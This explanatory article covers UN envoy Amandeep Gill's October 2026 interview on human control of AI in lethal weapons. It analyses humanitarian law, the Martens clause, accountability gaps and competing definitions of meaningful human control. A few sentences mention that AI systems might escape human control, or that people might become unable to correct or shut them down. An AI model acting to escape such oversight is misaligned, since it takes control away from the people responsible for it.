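# Amandeep Gill's October 2026 call for human control of AI weapons

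## What did Amandeep Gill say, and in what setting?

Amandeep Singh Gill, an Indian diplomat, is the United Nations' special envoy for digital and emerging technologies and its top official on technology policy. In October 2026, he told a Russian newspaper that the use of AI in lethal weapons requires human control and respect for international law. He also said he does not think AI can destroy humanity by itself. He is most concerned that AI will make some people richer and more powerful while many others fall behind.

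These remarks touch on several disputes that long predate the interview. Governments have discussed since 2014 whether weapons that pick their own targets need their own rules, and armies have gone ahead with such weapons in the meantime. AI researchers disagree sharply about whether a very capable system could escape human control and kill people on a vast scale. Economists and linguists have begun to measure how AI affects incomes and the way people write, with mixed results so far.

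Kommersant, a Moscow business daily, published the interview on 12 October as *«Я не думаю, что ИИ способен уничтожить человечество сам по себе»* (2026), or "I don't think AI is capable of destroying humanity by itself". Its correspondent Lusine Balasyan asked the questions. The paper also published two shorter articles online the same afternoon, both based on this interview. *Замгенсека ООН призвал к ответственности при применении ИИ в военной сфере* (2026) reports the military remarks, and *Замгенсека ООН рассказал «Ъ» о способах регулирования ИИ* (2026) reprints the opening exchange and links to the rest. All three are in Russian. The English quotations below are translations, and Gill's own words may have differed slightly.

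### The forum in Moscow

Gill had come to Moscow for the second Global Digital Forum, a Russian-hosted conference on digital policy and technology. It ran from 8 to 10 October, according to *Second Global Digital Forum Concludes in Moscow* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet that was the event's general media partner. The fullest figures also come from a promotional source, Kommersant's *На Глобальном цифровом форуме подписали 150 соглашений* (2026), which appeared in the newspaper's section for partners' news. It reports more than 1,300 guests in Gorky Park, among them 750 experts from 111 countries, as well as over 60 sessions and 150 signed agreements and memoranda.

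The hosts used the forum to promote digital sovereignty, a country's ability to run its technology on its own data and infrastructure. Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy head of the presidential administration, told the forum that the United States and China come close to full sovereignty in AI and that Russia is not far behind, except in microelectronics. Deputy Foreign Minister Alexander Alimov told Sputnik that the forum had increased interest in Russian technology among countries of the Global South and had confirmed positions that Russia and developing countries share at the UN. Having a senior UN official in the hall is useful to a government making that case.

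Explaining why he went, Gill told Kommersant that he had also attended the first forum, in Nizhny Novgorod in 2025, and that he values the chance to meet companies, scientists and ministers from many countries and tell them about the UN's work. On 9 October he spoke from the platform about education. Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *В ООН призвали развивать понимание ИИ в школах и бизнесе* (2026), which relays a story by the news agency TASS, reports that he urged schools and small businesses to learn what AI can and cannot do, and warned that careless adoption could harm people's cognitive abilities. The article does not mention weapons, which came up when Balasyan interviewed him.

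Russia was at war in Ukraine at the time, and in UN talks it has long opposed a new treaty on autonomous weapons. Gill names no country in the news item on weapons, but little can be inferred from this, since a UN envoy needs every government to keep talking to him and would likely use general wording in any capital.

### How he ranked the risks

Balasyan asked which dangers of poorly regulated AI are the most serious over the next five to ten years. Gill did not accept the time frame, telling Kommersant that risks can be arranged by date but also by impact and vulnerability, and that the UN prefers to ask which people and institutions are more exposed. He said arguments about timing can turn into pointless disputes over how many angels fit on the head of a pin and distract from the substance.

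The choice partly determines the ranking that follows. Asking who is most vulnerable puts harms that fall unevenly at the top, such as lost work, poor access to technology, or pressure on languages with few speakers. A catastrophe that would strike everyone has no obvious place on such a list, however likely it is. Timing also matters more than the joke about angels implies, because a government that expects a danger in two years has to prepare quite differently from one that expects it in twenty. Gill's approach makes sense for an organization of 193 member states, most of which build no advanced AI and worry about being left out. But it sets a priority without estimating how large each risk is.

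In this view, the greatest risk is deeper inequality. Gill said AI makes some people "richer and more influential" and leaves many others behind. He was referring to inequality both between countries, some of which are already lagging, and within each society, where a few will gain enormously and many will benefit little.

Gill then said that AI may cause homogenization, a loss of differences between cultures and between languages. The world has thousands of languages and many cultural and economic outlooks on AI, and he thinks they deserve respect, or even, as he put it, reverence.

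He then listed risks to human rights, "free will", human control and accountability. (The Russian text has "free will", but UN texts usually use "human agency", and he may well have used that phrase.) Turning next to jobs, Gill said he believes AI can improve lives in the long run, but he expects upheaval in the labour market in the short and medium term, including for creative workers.

The headline presents the remark about extinction as a direct quotation from Gill. He denies that AI could destroy humanity "by itself", which leaves open what people might do with AI, or what might happen if they gave it control of something dangerous. He is speaking in the first person and giving a personal judgement, not the finding of any UN body. In the line under the headline, Kommersant promises advice on how states can protect society from a loss of control over AI, meaning a situation in which people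 can no longer direct, correct or shut down a system. So the interview treats loss of control as a real concern, even though the headline rules out its most extreme result.

### What he said about weapons

The UN has been trying for years to develop standards for AI. According to Kommersant's summary of Gill's position, states do not have to wait for them, because they can already rely on international norms and humanitarian law, including in military matters. The newspaper reports that he said powers that put digital technology into lethal weapons should follow the principles of humanity and existing law. Gill also cited the Martens clause, the old treaty rule that principles of humanity and the public conscience still apply where no treaty does. He said that humanitarian considerations and taboos become prominent with every powerful technology, whether nuclear, biological or chemical.

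Gill then said that companies must answer for unsafe products they put on the market, and that commanders answer for their own actions and for compliance with humanitarian law.

The call for human control is the part of Gill's remarks most likely to be repeated, but the news item supports it less directly than the rest. The reporter paraphrases it as one of several principles for using AI, alongside responsibility and accountability. Kommersant's summary of the item ties human control directly to lethal weapons. This is a fair reading given the item's subject, and Gill also included human control in his general list of things at risk. But the item does not explain what he thinks human control consists of, and it mentions neither a ban nor a new treaty. It also does not address cases in which a commander follows the instructions and the manufacturer has met every standard, but the weapon still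 hits the wrong people.

"AI in lethal weapons" can refer to two different things. One is an autonomous weapon system, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. For example, an aircraft may circle over an area and search for enemy radar. Its operators decide where to send it and what kind of target it should look for. After launch, its software compares the signals its sensors pick up with a stored description of the target, and when the match is good enough, the aircraft dives and explodes. The operators may not know in advance which radar it will hit, or when. Participants in UN talks call the lethal kind lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS, while campaigners and headline writers prefer "killer robots". Such a weapon does not need AI in the modern sense, since a simple sensor and a fixed rule can be enough.

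A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or actions to a person, who then decides whether to attack. It might search drone video and intercepted calls and produce a list of buildings that enemy fighters seem to be using. An officer then approves or rejects each entry. The weapon used to strike an approved building may be an ordinary bomb.

Human control generally means people's ability to understand, limit, direct and stop a weapon's use of force. Hardly any government objects to the phrase at that level, but they disagree about what it requires in practice. It also means something different for each type of system. People have to control an autonomous weapon mostly beforehand, by choosing the target type, area and duration, and perhaps by having a way to call the weapon back. With decision-support software, a person makes the final choice by definition, but an officer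 with a long list and little time may not really judge each entry.

Gill appealed to international humanitarian law, which is the law of armed conflict. It limits whom and what the warring parties may attack and by what means, and it binds all sides no matter who started the war. Most of it is in the Geneva Conventions of 1949, their additional protocols of 1977 and customary law. It is separate from human rights law, which also applies in peacetime. None of its treaties deals specifically with autonomous weapons, which helps explain why Gill invoked a clause about cases that treaties do not cover.

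Governments have tried to fill the gap mainly through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN arms treaty. The treaty is a framework to which members add protocols on particular weapons, such as the 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind. Members held their first meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2014, and at the end of 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts to take the subject further. The group is open to all the treaty's member states, and diplomats rather than specialists do much of the talking. It works by consensus, so a single government can block a result.

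### The envoy and his office

Gill chaired this group in its first two years, 2017 and 2018. He had joined India's diplomatic service in 1992 and worked on disarmament and strategic technologies, according to Zee News' *Indian diplomat Amandeep Singh Gill appointed as UN chief's Envoy on Technology*. From 2016 to 2018 he was India's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, a separate negotiating forum in Geneva. The American Bazaar credits him with helping to secure consensus recommendations on AI in lethal autonomous weapons in both years he chaired the group. So when he briefly mentions human control and accountability to a newspaper, he knows how much each has been argued over, and he has long practice in finding wording that no delegation will object to.

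He then moved from arms control to broader technology policy. He ran the staff work of a UN panel on digital cooperation in 2018 and 2019, and later headed a research project on digital health and AI in Geneva. Secretary-General António Guterres chose him as Envoy on Technology on 10 June 2022, according to the United Nations' *Highlights of the Noon Briefing by Stephane Dujarric* (2022). The United Nations' *Who we are* dates his present title and mandate from 1 January 2025.

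Gill's rank is Under-Secretary-General, which the Russian press shortens to *замгенсека*, literally "deputy of the secretary-general". A hasty translation can turn this into Deputy Secretary-General, a different post whose single holder is second in command of the UN. The many Under-Secretaries-General are in the tier below. Gill's rank still gave him a place in Guterres's senior leadership team, according to the Geneva Graduate Institute's *UN Secretary-General Appoints Professor Amandeep Singh Gill as his Envoy on Technology* (2022).

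Gill leads the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The office guides work on the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy that UN members adopted in 2024. It also advises the UN's leadership on technology and coordinates UN agencies' work in the field. Its website, which announces *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026*, lists among the office's AI activities a scientific panel that assesses evidence for member states and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Weapons are mostly outside the office's remit. The UN's Office for Disarmament Affairs provides the secretariat for the Geneva talks, and governments do the negotiating.

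Gill's office cannot bind any state. Governments take on legal duties by joining treaties, and an envoy can only convene, advise and try to persuade them. In an Associated Press interview published by Fortune, *The UN’s tech policy chief is optimistic about AI* (Peltz, 2023), Gill argued that the UN can link a new commitment on AI to human rights treaties that governments have already signed, and that this creates "a kind of compliance pressure". In TIME's *Amandeep Singh Gill* (2024), he said that binding norms are hard to negotiate these days and that purely voluntary commitments widen the accountability gap. He took the same approach in Moscow, where he had no new treaty to cite and appealed to obligations that states have already accepted under humanitarian law.

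### Has his view changed?

His message on inequality has hardly changed. When Peltz asked him in September 2023 what kept him up at night, he said that society might be deluded about what AI can do, and that technological and economic power might gather in a few hands. He added that he was "overall very optimistic about AI". He also complained about discussions of AI as "promise and peril", which he associated with people who already have power over the technology, and wanted more attention to access and opportunity. The remark about angels on a pin shows similar impatience. He was already concerned about languages in 2024, when he told TIME that countries of the Global South will have to train or adapt models for their own languages, and praised Bhashini, an Indian project that lets farmers use AI in their own languages.

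Gill's views on extinction are harder to compare because he did not bring it up in either of those conversations. The omission in 2023 is notable because, a few months earlier, the heads of leading AI companies had signed a public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Given an open question about his fears, Gill talked about delusion and concentrated power. In 2024 he did speak of catastrophe, but as a result of rivalry between states. He told TIME that the great powers had missed a chance in the mid-1950s to head off the nuclear arms race, that the Cuban Missile Crisis then took the world to the brink, and that governments should be more thoughtful this time. That view is compatible with believing that AI will not destroy humanity by itself, so the Moscow headline makes explicit something he had earlier left unsaid and does not show a change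 of mind.

There is one faint sign that Gill's position on weapons may have shifted. The Indian broadcaster NDTV ran an undated interview with him under a headline that includes the phrases "AI Needs Rules, Not Panic" and "A Ban on All Killer Robots". If the second phrase sums up a demand by Gill, he went further there than in the Russian news item, which mentions no ban, but it may equally describe a question he was asked. In 2023 Guterres, his superior, urged governments to conclude a treaty by 2026 that would prohibit lethal autonomous weapons that function without human control and regulate the others. If Gill supports a ban of that kind, it and his call for human control would be two ways of stating the same policy, and he used the milder one in Moscow. A ban on all autonomous weapons, including those under human control, would be much more radical, and the headline is not enough to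 attribute that position to him.

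## What does international law already require of an AI weapon?

According to Kommersant's summary, Gill says states can already rely on existing law. Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of more than 270 civil society groups, told a UN committee that new weapons are appearing "without specific legal rules or limits to govern their use". These statements can both be true, because the general rules on attacks cover every weapon, including future ones, but none of them mentions autonomy. The diplomats who wrote most of these rules in the 1970s expected humans to make the decisions.

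Most of these rules are in the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, which lawyers call Additional Protocol I. By June 2025, 175 states had ratified it, according to the encyclopedia entry *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it but never ratified it, and Israel, Turkey and Gill's country, India, did not sign it. All six make armed drones. They still have to obey most of what follows, because the main rules also bind states as custom, a general practice that states accept as law, though a state outside the treaty has more room to argue about the details.

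### A drone, a launcher and a farmer's lorry

Suppose an army wants to destroy its enemy's lorry-mounted rocket launchers. An officer releases a drone to search a ten-by-ten-kilometre area of farmland for two hours and strike any vehicle that matches a stored model of the launcher. Nobody chooses which vehicles it strikes. A farmer in the area is driving a lorry of the same make, carrying irrigation pipes under a tarpaulin.

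The first requirement is distinction. Under Article 48, armies must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and may direct operations only against military objectives. Article 52 defines a military objective as an object that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Before launch, the officer can judge that rocket launchers as a class plainly qualify, but cannot judge the farmer's lorry, because no one on the officer's side has seen it. Software will compare the lorry's shape and heat with the stored model, and the only human judgement involved is the earlier decision that the software is good enough for this place.

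Where the drone searches matters as much as its software. Suppose tests show that the program mistakes one civilian lorry in 200 for a launcher. If two lorries cross the farmland during the search, the chance of a wrong match is about one in a hundred. If the search area includes a motorway that carries a thousand lorries in that time, the officer should expect about five wrong matches. The protocol forbids attacks by any means that cannot be directed at a specific military objective, or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. Releasing the drone over the motorway would probably break that rule even without a new treaty on AI, which is the best evidence for Gill's view.

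The rule also depends on facts that change during the flight. Article 41 protects anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, so a launcher crew waving a white flag may not be attacked, but a program that looks for launchers will not detect the flag unless someone designed it to. The protocol also requires attackers who are unsure whether a person is a civilian to presume that they are, and there is a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes. To apply these presumptions, a designer has to set how close a match must be before the drone strikes, and no treaty specifies that threshold.

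Proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. Say the drone finds a real launcher, but the farmer has stopped next to it to ask for directions. Article 51 forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, and the advantage depends on the situation. Destroying the launcher gives the attacker a large advantage if it is about to fire on a town, but very little an hour before a ceasefire.

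Schmitt (2013), a scholar of the law of war, argues that people can make much of this judgement in advance. In his example, a commander presets the maximum civilian harm the weapon may cause to destroy one tank. The starting limit has to be very conservative, and operators must be able to change it as the fighting changes. Software could then raise the limit for a tank in a large group, or adjust it according to whether the tank is heading to or from the front. Schmitt concedes that choosing the limit is highly subjective, but he points out that humanitarian law holds commanders to a standard of reasonableness, and that people also make mistakes when something unexpected happens.

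The campaign group Human Rights Watch, in *Heed the Call* (2018), denies that this is possible. Lawyers usually test proportionality by asking what a reasonable military commander would have done, and the group argues that such a person weighs ethical as well as legal considerations, case by case, in more situations than anyone can program for. In the farmland example, Schmitt's method works if the drone's sensors detect the people near the launcher and the commander's estimate of the launcher's value stays roughly right until the strike. That estimate may well hold for a two-hour search in open country but probably not for a two-week one, which suggests that whether presetting is acceptable depends more on the length of the search than on any general truth about machines.

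The law also requires precautions. Article 57 places these duties on people, "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm, and warn civilians if circumstances permit. "Feasible" means practically possible given military and humanitarian considerations. The officer can take most of these steps before the drone takes off, for instance by checking the area with a surveillance aircraft or by searching at night, when farm traffic is light. Schmitt thinks the duty to choose the less harmful means is the key to the controversy. If a remotely piloted drone could destroy the launcher with less danger to civilians and no real military cost, using the autonomous one is illegal. If the autonomous drone would be more accurate, banning it would put civilians at greater risk.

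Even after launch, attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that civilian harm would be excessive. A drone with no radio link cannot alert its operators to either problem. On a stricter reading of the rule, commanders must therefore keep some way to call off the attack wherever this is feasible. An army might argue instead that the duty never arises if nobody learns of the problem, but that reading would reward commanders for not knowing. Nobody can call back an artillery shell either, but it lands within a few minutes, at a place its crew chose.

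### The review before an army buys the weapon

Article 36 of the protocol requires a legal review long before the officer is given a drone. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Under *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), reviewers first check whether a treaty or custom bans the weapon, then whether its expected use would comply with the general rules, and finally, if no rule covers it, whether it accords with humanity and public conscience. They do not have to foresee every possible misuse.

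Reviewers could approve the launcher-hunting drone with conditions, such as use only in open country and for no more than two hours per search, and the army would write these into its operating procedures. The ICRC also advises a new review when a modification alters a weapon's function. A software update that changes what the drone recognizes as a launcher would seem to count as such a modification, though an army that updates its software every week may be reluctant to accept that.

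The Article 36 review is the existing rule best suited to AI and also one of the easiest to neglect. The article does not prescribe a procedure, and in 2006 only a limited number of states were known to have one. Governments do not have to publish their findings. *The development of new anti-personnel weapons* (2017) describes the article as codifying an older customary duty to apply the law in good faith, which would also bind states outside the protocol. Schmitt agrees that those states must review a new weapon before they use it, but he sees no customary duty to start during development and no consensus that they must also review tactics.

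National policy can be stricter than the treaties, but it is easier to undo. A Pentagon directive quoted by Schmitt required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment in the use of force". According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), a Defense Department memo in January 2026 apparently dropped this requirement. A memo cannot repeal the customary rules on distinction and proportionality, but those rules only imply human control, by imposing duties on people.

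If police or border guards used the same drone in peacetime, human rights law would apply instead, and it allows lethal force only as a last resort to protect life. Human Rights Watch expects such uses in law enforcement (*A Hazard to Human Rights*, 2025).

### The Martens clause

Gill invoked the Martens clause to cover whatever the rules leave out. He was speaking in Russia, the home country of Fyodor Martens, the diplomat and jurist who wrote the clause. Tsar Nicholas II had proposed a peace conference in The Hague, and 26 states met there from 18 May to 29 July 1899, according to *The Role and Importance of the Hague Conferences*, published by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. The great powers wanted a treaty setting out the rights and duties of occupying armies, but smaller states feared that the proposed rules gave civilians too little protection. According to Human Rights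 Watch, Martens broke the deadlock with a paragraph that let people who fought an occupier claim at least some protection if the treaty's articles did not cover them.

The paragraph is in the preamble to the 1899 *Convention with respect to the laws and customs of war on land*. The delegates declared that they did not mean to leave unwritten cases to the "arbitrary judgment of the military Commanders". Until a more complete code existed, populations and belligerents would remain under principles of international law from the usages of civilized nations, the laws of humanity and the requirements of the public conscience. This was a stopgap, and the delegates were concerned especially with the convention's articles on who counts as a lawful fighter, not with new weapons.

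Additional Protocol I puts the Martens Clause in its first article and omits the earlier words about a more complete code, so the clause no longer reads as temporary. In cases that neither the protocol nor another agreement covers, it places civilians and combatants under the "protection and authority" of principles of international law derived from "established custom", "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

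Gill gave a shorter version to Kommersant, saying that the principles of humanity and the demands of public conscience must govern everything that existing law does not cover. He leaves out custom, perhaps because he counts it as existing law. He also has humanity and conscience govern directly, while the treaty's protection comes from principles of international law derived from these sources. Lawyers have argued about this difference for decades, and Gill's phrasing favours one side, though the wording of a translated interview should not be pressed too hard.

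An analysis on the ICRC's blog (2017) describes two readings of the Martens Clause. On the narrow reading, the clause only confirms that customary law still binds states where no treaty rule applies, so it cannot forbid a weapon by itself. On the broad reading, which human rights organizations often prefer, humanity and public conscience are sources of law in their own right, and a weapon that offends against them is illegal even if no other rule covers it. Human Rights Watch objects that the narrow reading makes two of the clause's three terms redundant. It also describes a middle position, held by the jurist Antonio Cassese, that lawyers should interpret a doubtful rule in the way that best fits humanity and public conscience.

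The International Court of Justice (1996), the UN's highest court, had a chance to settle what the Martens clause does when the General Assembly asked it whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. Britain argued for a narrow reading of the clause, on the principle that a state may do whatever no rule forbids. The judges affirmed that the clause still applies and called it "an effective means of addressing the rapid evolution of military technology", but did not explain what it does. They found no comprehensive ban on nuclear weapons in either treaty or customary law. They held that using such weapons "would generally be contrary" to humanitarian law but, by the president's casting vote, declined to decide the case of a state whose survival is at stake. Reaching Critical Will, in *International Court of Justice and its 1996 advisory opinion*, reads this as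 a ruling that nuclear weapons are "generally illegal", which goes somewhat further than the court did.

The outcome favours the narrow or middle reading. Nuclear weapons were the obvious candidate for a ban based on public conscience alone, and the General Assembly had repeatedly called their use illegal in its resolutions. The court weighed those resolutions against the continuing practice of deterrence and found no settled rule. Anyone who wants the clause to ban autonomous weapons faces the same obstacle, because militarily powerful states are building them.

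Human Rights Watch thinks the clause requires a ban anyway. On humanity, it argues that humane treatment takes compassion as well as legal and ethical judgement, and that machines lack people's inner resistance to killing. In the group's view, even a perfectly accurate machine would violate dignity, because it cannot grasp the value of the life it ends and so treats a person as an object. As evidence of public conscience, the group cites open letters by experts, the 26 states that supported a ban by July 2018, and opinion polls. In a 2013 survey of Americans by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, 55 per cent opposed the trend toward using such weapons, as did 73 per cent of active-duty military personnel.

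The clause's opening words limit it to cases that treaties do not cover. One reply is therefore that the clause has no gap to fill, because the protocol's rules already cover every attack with every weapon. But the court invoked the clause in a case about nuclear weapons, to which the same general rules apply, so this reply is less decisive than it looks.

A better reply to the point about compassion is that an artillery shell has no feelings either, and the law's standard of humanity applies to the people who fire it. By that standard, the officer who keeps the drone over farmland for two hours has exercised judgement, though earlier than a pilot would. Human Rights Watch's argument is aimed at weapons without meaningful human control, and it is far stronger against a drone that targets individual people than against one that targets launchers. The polling evidence is thin. A 55 per cent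 majority in one country is hardly a dictate of public conscience, and the group itself warns that answers depend on how the pollster words the question.

The Martens Clause has had most effect when people have used it to persuade governments to write a treaty. In the early 1990s, campaigners and ICRC lawyers invoked humanity and public conscience against lasers designed to blind soldiers, and in 1995 the members of the CCW banned them before any army had used them widely. Diplomats have also put versions of the clause into the preambles of most weapons treaties since 1925.

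### Who answers for a wrong strike?

Suppose the drone hits the farmer's lorry and kills him. Under Article 85 of the protocol, wilfully making civilians the object of attack is a war crime. Wilfully launching an indiscriminate attack is also a war crime if the attacker knows that it will cause excessive harm. An officer who sent the drone to kill farmers is guilty, just as if the weapon had been a rifle. The case is harder if the officer knew that wrong matches were likely and did not care. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted that "wilfully" includes recklessness, but the International Criminal Court's statute sets a stricter standard of intent and knowledge. If the officer took every precaution and the software still failed, the officer has committed no crime.

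Under the doctrine of command responsibility in Articles 86 and 87, superiors answer for a subordinate's breach if they knew of it, or should have known from the information they had, and did not take all feasible measures to prevent or punish it. A drone is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime, so the doctrine applies only if a person under the commander has committed one. Otherwise, the commander answers only for his or her own decision to attack. Gill is right that commanders are responsible for their actions and for compliance with the law, but this does not make them guilty every time a weapon in their unit kills the wrong person.

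Critics call the remaining problem the accountability gap, and Amoroso re-examines it as one of the main arguments for a ban. Human Rights Watch (2024) argues that it is legally difficult and arguably unfair to convict operators for acts of a weapon they could not predict or control, and that civil claims against manufacturers face further obstacles. Victims would then see no one punished, and armies would have less reason to be careful.

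Existing law closes part of the gap. An operator who releases a weapon among civilians without being able to predict what it will hit has already made a culpable choice, so a prosecutor can focus on the launch rather than the machine's later behaviour. Schmitt notes that the commander's decision does not excuse others involved in the attack. States must also suppress breaches that fall short of war crimes, and they can punish negligence under their own military law. Honest mistakes by human soldiers are not crimes, so the law already leaves some deaths without a culprit. Autonomous weapons still add a problem. Investigators can ask a soldier who mistakenly fired on the lorry why he did so, but when a drone makes that mistake, no person saw the target and chose to fire, and the designers, testers and officers can each point to someone else.

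A state can be responsible for a violation even if no individual is found guilty. Under Article 91, a warring party that violates the protocol must pay compensation if the case demands it, and it is responsible for everything its soldiers do. If the army released the drone without adequate precautions, the state is liable even if no court could convict the officer. But if the strike complied with every rule and still killed the farmer, the state owes no compensation. A state that does owe compensation rarely pays unless another government presses the claim.

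Gill's remark that companies must answer for unsafe products goes beyond humanitarian law, which imposes duties on warring parties and individuals. Product liability comes from national law, and American courts, for example, largely shield contractors that built equipment to the government's specifications. Existing international norms give states much less to rely on in holding companies responsible than Gill's confidence in those norms implies.

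### The comparison with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons

Governments have written some of the taboos Gill mentioned to Kommersant into law much more fully than others. The table adds two weapons he did not mention, because they resemble autonomous weapons more closely than those he did.

| Weapon | Main treaties | What they forbid |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 1925 protocol, 1993 convention | Use, development, production and stockpiling |
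| Biological | 1925 protocol, 1972 convention | Use, development, production and stockpiling |
| Nuclear | 2017 treaty | Use and possession, but no nuclear-armed state has joined |
| Blinding lasers | 1995 CCW protocol | Use and transfer |
| Anti-personnel mines | 1997 convention | Use, production, stockpiling and transfer |

Nuclear weapons show that a taboo can work without a treaty that binds the countries concerned. No one has used them in war since 1945, although the countries that have them reject the 2017 treaty banning them. Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory Opinion of the International Court of Justice on Nuclear Weapons* (2026) traces that treaty, which entered into force in January 2021, partly to the court's finding that no comprehensive ban existed. If so, governments took two decades after that finding to adopt a ban.

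People abhor gas, germs and blinding lasers because of what they do to the human body. An autonomous drone usually kills with ordinary explosives, and people object to how the attack comes about. A photograph of the wound will not show whether a person or a program chose the target, which makes it harder to build a taboo like the one against gas.

Like AI, many of the chemicals that could serve as weapons also have civilian uses. The 1993 convention deals with this by banning toxic chemicals for hostile purposes and sending inspectors to declared plants, but software is much harder to inspect. A program that recognizes launchers may share most of its code with one that counts lorries at a port, and an army can copy it at almost no cost. A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can look identical and differ only in a setting that a soldier changes before take-off. Inspectors could not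 verify a ban by counting drones, so negotiators would probably have to regulate how armies use them.

It is also too late to copy the ban on lasers. In 2018 Human Rights Watch wrote that fully autonomous weapons did not exist. *World must rein in autonomous weapons* (Larson, 2026) quotes Laurent Gisel, head of the ICRC's arms unit, as saying that autonomous weapon systems are already in use on the battlefield, although experts had not confirmed any use of fully autonomous ones to target people directly. The ICRC wants to prohibit only those whose effects operators cannot adequately predict and those that target people, because it sees the biggest risks of violations there. Existing law arguably forbids many uses of the unpredictable kind, since no one can properly direct them, but it contains no general rule against a weapon that selects human targets, provided that it can tell fighters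 from civilians.

Mines are a closer comparison to AI weapons than any of the weapons Gill named, because a mine also strikes whatever sets it off, long after the person who laid it has gone. A 1907 Hague convention on naval mines prohibits unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them.

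## What counts as human control of a weapon?

The 1907 rule on drifting mines sets an unusually exact limit of one hour. Kommersant does not report Gill proposing a comparable test of human control. Lawyers, officials and philosophers have proposed several tests, but they disagree even about whether a person has to see the target.

### In, on and out of the loop

The usual way to sort weapons is by what a person does at the moment of attack. A human is "in the loop" if the weapon waits for someone to approve each attack, "on the loop" if it attacks by itself while someone watches and can veto, and "out of the loop" if a person only launches it. Human Rights Watch popularized these labels in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*. They are still the most common shorthand, but they give little information about how much control the human has.

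Many warships carry a radar-guided gun, such as the American Phalanx, to shoot down incoming missiles. In automatic mode it detects, tracks and fires on its own, but a sailor can stop it, so a human is on the loop. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers the last three kilometres in ten seconds, which hardly gives the sailor time to check whether the radar is tracking a missile or a friendly aircraft. The more important decision comes earlier, when the captain switches the gun to automatic and chooses which sector it covers. On the open sea, during an attack, the captain can be fairly sure that anything approaching fast and low is a missile. Near a busy airport, the crew has much less control, even though they can still stop the gun.

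Some loitering munitions, such as Israel's Harpy, are drones that circle in search of radar and dive on it. Suppose one crew sends such a drone for ten minutes to a desert air base where scouts have just seen a radar, and another sends one for six hours along a coast with several ports. Both crews are out of the loop, meaning that neither approves the strike, but only the first knows almost exactly what its drone will hit.

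A target-recommendation program gets the most reassuring label because an officer approves every strike. But if it lists 200 buildings during an eight-hour shift, the officer has less than two and a half minutes for each. Even an officer who reviews each building carefully sees only the evidence the program selected. If men visit one of the buildings every evening to play cards, a neighbour might know that, but the officer won't if nobody has entered it in the database.

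The labels identify who acts last, but not what that person knows or how much time he or she has. With this problem in mind, Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty rule on weapons reviews, began to promote the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes later set out the reasoning in a paper for the group. Almost everyone rejects a machine that uses force with no human control. But a person who presses a button whenever a computer gives a signal, without understanding the situation, does not control the force either. So the word "control" needs an adjective, and people disagree about what that adjective should require. Roff and Moyes wanted predictable and reliable technology, accurate information for the user about the weapon and its surroundings, a chance to judge and intervene in time, and someone accountable.

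### The Red Cross limits

The ICRC relies mostly on decisions that people make before launch. Its 2021 position recommends banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and limiting all others. Under those limits, armies would restrict the types of target, for instance to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. They would also restrict how long the weapon operates, over what area and on what scale, so that a person can still make a judgement about the specific attack. The ICRC also suggests keeping such weapons away from civilians, and it wants people to supervise them and be able to intervene or switch them off in time.

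These limits respond to the fact that the user of an autonomous weapon "does not choose, or even know, the specific target(s)", as Article 36 (2024) stressed to UN negotiators. People can therefore exercise control only by limiting what the weapon could encounter.

The launcher-hunting drone from the previous section ran about a 1 per cent risk of a wrong match because only two lorries crossed the farmland during its two-hour search. If it searched four times the area for ten hours, at the same traffic density, it would encounter about 40 lorries and the risk would rise to about 18 per cent. Its software would be the same, and it would still be labelled "out of the loop". The officer's knowledge would also go out of date, because a reconnaissance flight at dawn reveals little about who will be on the road in the afternoon.

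The ICRC sets no figures, probably because none would suit every weapon. A two-hour limit would be far too loose on a road full of refugees and needlessly strict for a weapon that attacks only submarines in mid-ocean. Keeping weapons away from civilians is the hardest limit to apply generally. An automatic gun that protects a city from missiles has civilians all around it, and no government is likely to switch it off for that reason. The ICRC offers this limit as an example of what states could require, so its position does not rule out such a gun.

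### The American standard

The United States has had a written policy on autonomous weapons since Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter issued one in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09), may not last much longer. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the department 90 days to update the directive. It is unclear whether the department met that deadline, which fell in early September. The January 2026 memo that apparently dropped the requirement for human judgment makes the policy still more uncertain.

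The directive's 2023 text still requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not require anyone to approve each attack. American diplomats told Gill's group in 2018 that no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation.

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. The launcher-hunting drone is autonomous because its operators select only a type of vehicle. A homing missile that finds its target after launch can still count as semi-autonomous if its crew uses tactics that make it likely to encounter only the target they selected. The classification therefore depends partly on how soldiers use a weapon, which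 isn't reflected in the loop labels.

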